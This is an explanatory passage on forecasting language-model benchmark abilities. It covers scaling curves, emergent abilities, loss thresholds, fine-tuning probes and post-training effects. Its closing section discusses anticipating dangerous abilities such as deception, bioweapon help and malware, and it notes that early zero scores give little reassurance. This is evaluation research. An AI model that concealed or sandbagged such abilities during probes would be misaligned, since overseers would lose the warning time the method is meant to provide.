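Both curves assume that the large model is a bigger version of the small ones, trained on the same mixture in the same way. Developers often break that assumption towards the end of pretraining. Bhagia and colleagues measured their OLMo 2 targets before mid-training began, so their forecast errors do not include its effect, which can be much larger than those errors. For example, a later training stage with a new mixture nearly tripled daVinci-LLM's MATH score.

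A developer cannot adjust a forecast for late training on benchmark problems by adding a fixed bonus, because the gain can depend on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that including the GSM8K and MATH training problems in a short final phase with a falling learning rate improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, so a bonus estimated on the small model would have made the forecast for the large one far too high. Meta left those training sets out of the data for its released models.

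It also used short final phases to judge new data. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training, it lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new data and the rest from the usual mixture. A developer could include mid-training in a forecast in a similar way, by putting every small model through a scaled-down version of the planned final phase and fitting the curves to the results. The developer would still need models of several sizes to see whether the gain from the final phase shrinks as models grow.

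Post-training also breaks the link between loss and accuracy, by changing how the model answers. The size of the effect depends on the test. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. On math problems where the model writes out its solution, Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the score of their fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model from 12.8% to 17.5%, and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 22.0% to 27.8%.

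Final scores also depend on the amount of post-training. When the same team fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model with repeated passes through the same data, its mathematics scores rose until about eight passes, while its scores on logic, code, tables and commonsense peaked after two to four. Forecasters therefore have to specify which post-training they assume.

Developers can also raise a score without changing the weights, by using more computation on each question. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model of Qi and colleagues scored 27.8% with one answer per problem and 34.8% when its most common answer out of 16 was scored. At least one of the 16 was right on 58.4% of problems. The model assigns the same probability to the reference solution in all three cases, so a curve that maps each loss to a single accuracy cannot predict all three numbers.

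The mismatch is worse for models that reason at length before answering. They may write thousands of tokens, try several approaches and correct earlier mistakes, so they would rarely write the short reference solution whose probability is measured. None of the forecasts above covers a model trained to reason this way, and taking 16 separate answers is only roughly analogous. Anyone forecasting a base model's mathematics score should therefore specify how many answers the model gets and how long each may be. If the developer plans to allow long reasoning, the second curve needs new points from models that reason in the same way.

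## What can be said about an ability that still scores at chance?

Extrapolating from small models works only when they already score above chance. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, for example, could cover only programming problems that its small models had solved at least once. On a test where every model guesses, the curve is flat whether the ability will appear after twice as much training or never. Developers can still learn something, mainly by training the model briefly on the task and checking whether its score rises.

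### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As training computation increases, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. They collected examples from several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

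| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

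Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how easily researchers can misread a chance-level score. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model might have failed because it reads only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right, with about eight times GPT-3's computation, and it scored well above chance.

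Wei and colleagues warn that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears, and later results support this. In their survey, writing out intermediate steps began to help on mathematical word problems only in a LaMDA model trained with 1.3 × 10²³ operations. The 7.5-billion-parameter baseline that Cui and colleagues trained on mathematics-rich text scored 35.8% on GSM8K after about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a twentieth as many.

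### Does the scoring create the jump?

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps in scores come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from sudden changes in the model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that emergence typically appears under all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match, while a continuous metric such as the probability of the correct answer should rise smoothly. Errors that compound across the steps of a solution would produce this pattern.

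Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers fell among small models whose scores had not improved. But they think the metric is only part of the explanation, because scores also jump on tests such as Word in Context, where the model only picks an option and there is no partial solution to reward. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise.

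The 152-million-parameter arithmetic model of Lee and colleagues lets us watch both measures at once. The loss in the table is the median over eight of the held-out problems, and the third column converts that loss into a typical probability for each token of the answer.

| Training tokens (millions) | Loss on the answers | Typical probability per token | Problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
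| 49 | 0.342 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.101 | 0.90 | 17 |
| 89 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 89 |
| 148 | 0.00055 | 0.9995 | 174 |

The model was learning something while it still solved nothing, which fits Schaeffer's explanation, but it is less clear what it was learning. According to Lee and colleagues, the loss gets close to what a model would achieve by guessing the digits while the exact-match score is still zero. Such a model has learned the layout of an answer and where the numbers go, but it can't calculate them. For this reason they used exact match, not loss, to decide when the skill had appeared. A falling loss while the score is still at chance is therefore weak evidence that the ability will follow.

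### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, tested whether continuous metrics remove the jump. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size.

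Models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were equal. On eight of the tests, including HellaSwag, TriviaQA and WinoGrande, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K and C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Twenty-eight smaller models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

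They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways. The average probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The second measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities over the four options and averages over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ Σ (y − p)²

where p is the probability that the model gives an option and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but the team does not count this as progress. Imagine a model that puts 70% on A and 10% on each other letter, whatever the question. If the correct letters are evenly spread, its Brier score is 1.02. When it learns to spread its bets evenly, the score improves to 0.75, although it still knows none of the answers. In Du and colleagues' runs, the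 Brier score was no better than that of random guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

This is good evidence that a continuous metric does not always remove a jump. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored probabilities. But on MMLU the cause may be the question format. When Yagoubi and colleagues removed the lettered options, even small models' scores rose early, so part of the threshold is probably the point at which a model learns to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues favor difficulty as the explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the beginning. GSM8K has no lettered options and began to improve at about the same loss as MMLU, which also suggests that format is not the whole explanation. However, Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric, and bits-per-byte distinguishes small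 models on that test.

The value of 2.2 does not carry over to other runs, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Even within one family of models, a small error in the threshold matters a great deal. With the number of tokens fixed, the loss curve used to forecast final scores simplifies to

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size would remove. An ability with threshold η then appears at N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). With the invented values L∞ = 1.8 and α = 0.25, a threshold of 2.2 requires a model of 39 × N₀ parameters, and a threshold of 2.1 requires 123 × N₀. Misjudging the threshold by 0.1 changes the required size threefold.

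### Fine-tuning as a probe

Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models past it. Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict the threshold using only models that had not reached it. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task moves the threshold towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. A checkpoint that scores at chance with worked examples in its prompt may score above chance after fine-tuning on 500 such examples.

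They took evenly spaced checkpoints from one training run and fine-tuned each on random subsets of a task's training data, some with only a few hundred examples. For a given amount of data, the score is flat at high loss and rises once the loss drops below a certain point. They modelled this as a flat line with an elbow:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, E is the loss at the elbow, B is the floor and A is the slope beyond the elbow. The elbow depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

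E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The last step sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. The values below are invented, with k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75.

| Examples | Loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 4,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.16 |
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.10 |
| 500 (fine-tuning) | 2.06 |
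| 8 (in the prompt) | 1.85 (forecast) |

A model with a loss of 2.0 would fail with eight examples in its prompt. Because it succeeds after fine-tuning on 500 examples, the developer can predict that later versions will succeed without fine-tuning once their loss reaches 1.85.

On a logarithmic scale, this extrapolation from 500 examples to 8 is twice as long as the whole measured range from 4,000 to 500. If a developer drew a straight line through the first and third rows, an error of 0.02 in the 500-example elbow would put the forecast off by 0.06. Snell and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the smallest subsets the most weight in the fit.

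Fine-tuning also slightly raises the score a model can get without learning the task. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, so a fine-tuned model can gain a few points by learning which answers are common. The formula includes an added term to account for this increase.

### How far ahead the probe can see

The team tested the method on four tasks that open models had already mastered to some degree. In the fourth, CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The team fitted the formula only to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama models, and compared the forecasts with the actual thresholds of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The table shows how much more computation the first model to succeed needed than the largest model used in the earliest successful forecast.

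| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, which is a loose standard by the team's own figures for larger models. They estimate that reducing the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 0.15 would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 there would correspond to a factor of two to three in size. The actual errors probably corresponded to a smaller factor, because loss falls faster in smaller models and the forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were well within the limit. The GSM8K result is also flawed because three of the checkpoints had technically passed the threshold already, though they scored below 3%, and because one forecast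 failed between two that succeeded.

The probe can also compare training data. OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ only in their training text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version would start scoring above chance on MMLU at a higher loss, measured on the same held-out web text. A random guess would have been right half the time, so this is only a first indication that the method can rank corpora.

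The most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning the models, the team predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning shifts the threshold on a harder task too.

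Snell and colleagues compare the range of their forecasts, about four times the computation, with that of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a factor of 1,000. Their probe has a much shorter range, but it works on abilities that still score at chance.

The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up learning that further pretraining would have brought anyway. They also suspect that the method works less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent over many steps, because training on one narrow task may not teach the other skills.

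### When two zeros differ

Two models that both score zero can differ in how ready they are to learn. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the model pretrained on code went on to solve 130 of 200 arithmetic problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved only 26. The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. The team ran further continuations with two seeds for each model, starting from checkpoints just before each model's scores began to rise. With randomly chosen data removed, the code model averaged 160.5 problems and the web model 129.5, a gap of 31 instead of 104. One would expect this narrowing if code made the model learn arithmetic sooner but not much better in the end. Learning sooner would matter to a developer with a short mid-training phase but might not to one with a long phase.

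More pretraining on the same text made much less difference. A 152-million-parameter model trained on 500 million tokens of web text and then 800 steps of arithmetic solved 129 problems. With 1 billion tokens of web text before the same arithmetic training, it solved 141. In another of the team's experiments, three runs that differed only in their seed solved 143, 146 and 155 problems, so a gap of 12 could easily be due to chance.

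A model can also score zero because of how the prompt is written. Lee and colleagues gave their trained models 783 arithmetic problems in several formats. Some models solved up to 99% of the problems when they were written as formulas or in the step-by-step wording used in training, but none solved more than 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Models that had never trained on arithmetic stayed below 2% in every format. Trying several formats can therefore reveal an ability that a single prompt misses, with far less computation than fine-tuning. It can't show whether a model is ready to learn an ability.

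### A probe repeated through a full training run

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a simpler use of fine-tuning during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model at the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. General pretraining covered about 4.2 trillion tokens, and mid-training covered another 600 billion, about a fifth of them mathematics and a fifth code. At several points the team briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same data and tested it, without using a formula or extrapolation.

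| Test, after brief fine-tuning | End of general pretraining (%) | End of mid-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35.83 | 74.12 |
| HumanEval+ | 43.29 | 73.78 |
| IFEval (strict) | 29.57 | 72.64 |
| MMLU | 44.17 | 72.63 |

MATH-500 is a subset of 500 MATH problems, and HumanEval+ adds more tests to HumanEval. The final probe made three passes through the fine-tuning data and all the earlier ones made two, so the two columns are not exactly comparable. Extra passes raised a small model's mathematics scores in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so the third pass probably added something here too, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 38-point gain. Comparing the first probe with the one taken 77% of the way through mid-training would be cleaner, because both made two passes.

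These scores were always above chance, so the probe measured progress and did not predict that an ability would appear. The rise in scores could reflect either hidden readiness or ordinary learning. The mid-training text included worked reasoning and instructions in a format close to the fine-tuning data, so the model may have gained mathematical skill, familiarity with the format, or both.

A brief fine-tuning probe can also understate a model's ability. In the last stretch of general pretraining, checkpoints without fine-tuning averaged 59.5% on a selection of MMLU questions, yet the probe at the end of that phase gave 44.17%. The question sets differ, and probably the prompts as well, but fine-tuning on general data can produce a lower score than a direct test. The released model scored 97.1% on MATH-500 after full fine-tuning and with long reasoning before each answer, 23 points above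 the last probe. Developers should compare probe scores with one another and treat the absolute level with caution.

### Which problems will post-training fix?

A low score might matter less if developers could predict which failures post-training will fix. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested how well such fixes can be predicted, using 18 post-training runs, most of them released by other groups. Each run started from one of two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, one that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning texts and one specialised in mathematics.

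Duan sampled each starting model up to 256 times on competition mathematics problems and each post-trained model 64 times. The analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in at most about 10% of attempts. The gain on a problem is the pass rate after post-training minus the pass rate before it.

The runs agreed about which problems improved. Duan measured this by splitting independent runs into two halves, averaging the gains in each half and correlating the two averages across problems. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all the runs is

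R = 2r / (1 + r)

and the highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach is √R. A correlation of 0.68 between halves gives R = 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.90, which is about what Duan found for both models. A developer therefore has something stable to predict. Signals available before post-training predicted it poorly.

| Signal, correlated with the gain | Reasoning model | Mathematics model |
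|---|---|---|
| Starting pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average probability of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Pass rate of a larger model from the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Highest correlation expected of any signal | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best signal captured 0.52²/0.95² = 0.30 of the predictable variation for the reasoning model and 0.45²/0.91² = 0.24 for the mathematics model. Combining all the signals did no better. Probabilities rank training corpora well, at least for code, but here the probability of a correct solution was a weak predictor of which problems would improve. Forecasting the score after post-training was easier, with 54% and 58% of the variation captured, because a model that starts higher tends to finish higher.

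The gains from one existing post-trained model predicted the gains from a new run better than any signal measured in advance, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for the two starting models. Some of that advantage is an artefact, because both gains subtract the same estimate of the starting pass rate, so an error in that estimate shifts both in the same direction. When Duan estimated the starting pass rate from separate samples for each gain, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for predictions from the larger model's pass rate.

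The result does not help much with a new pretraining run, which has no related post-trained models yet. A developer could not use an older model's gains instead, because the two starting models' gains correlated at only 0.25 on the 152 problems that both solved some of the time. The study also left out problems that a starting model never solved in its samples, which are the ones closest to an ability at the floor. It covers only competition mathematics and two small models.

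### Zeros in safety forecasts

Snell and colleagues present their method partly as a tool for anticipating dangerous abilities, such as deception or help with biological weapons and malicious software. Policymakers and developers need time to prepare for these abilities, and a test that detects an ability only once the model has it gives them none. A score of zero early in training reflects the current model and the prompt it received, and is not evidence that the finished model will lack the ability.

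A fine-tuning probe can give only limited reassurance because its forecasts don't extend far. Snell and colleagues' forecasts worked across at most a fourfold increase in computation, but PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's computation to rise above chance on Word in Context. The distances within a single run are larger still. In a run like Olmo 3's, with 5.9 trillion tokens, a probe after the first 200 billion would have to forecast about 30 times ahead to cover the rest of the run. If the fourfold limit held for the ability in question, a developer could cover the run by probing at 200 billion, 800 billion and 3.2 trillion tokens. For an ability like the one CommonsenseQA tests, where forecasts worked across less than a twofold increase, the probes would have to be more than twice as frequent.

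That schedule would still not cover mid-training and post-training, which change the relationship between loss and ability, so a developer would have to probe again after each. Later training data also matters. The model of Lee and colleagues failed to learn the arithmetic when its later training left out the worked examples. A forecast that does not account for a planned change in training data can miss the cause of the jump.

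If a probe produces a dangerous ability with a few hundred fine-tuning examples, the result is worth acting on whether the examples taught the ability or only brought it out, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can do the same. A failed probe is harder to interpret. The examples may have been too few or in the wrong form, and training on the whole task may not work for an attack that needs planning, coding and persistence. Testing the component skills separately would help, although nobody has shown that success on them predicts success on the whole task. Collecting good examples of a dangerous task is also risky, so developers will often have to probe with a harmless task that needs similar skills, and the accuracy of the forecast will then depend on how similar the two tasks are.
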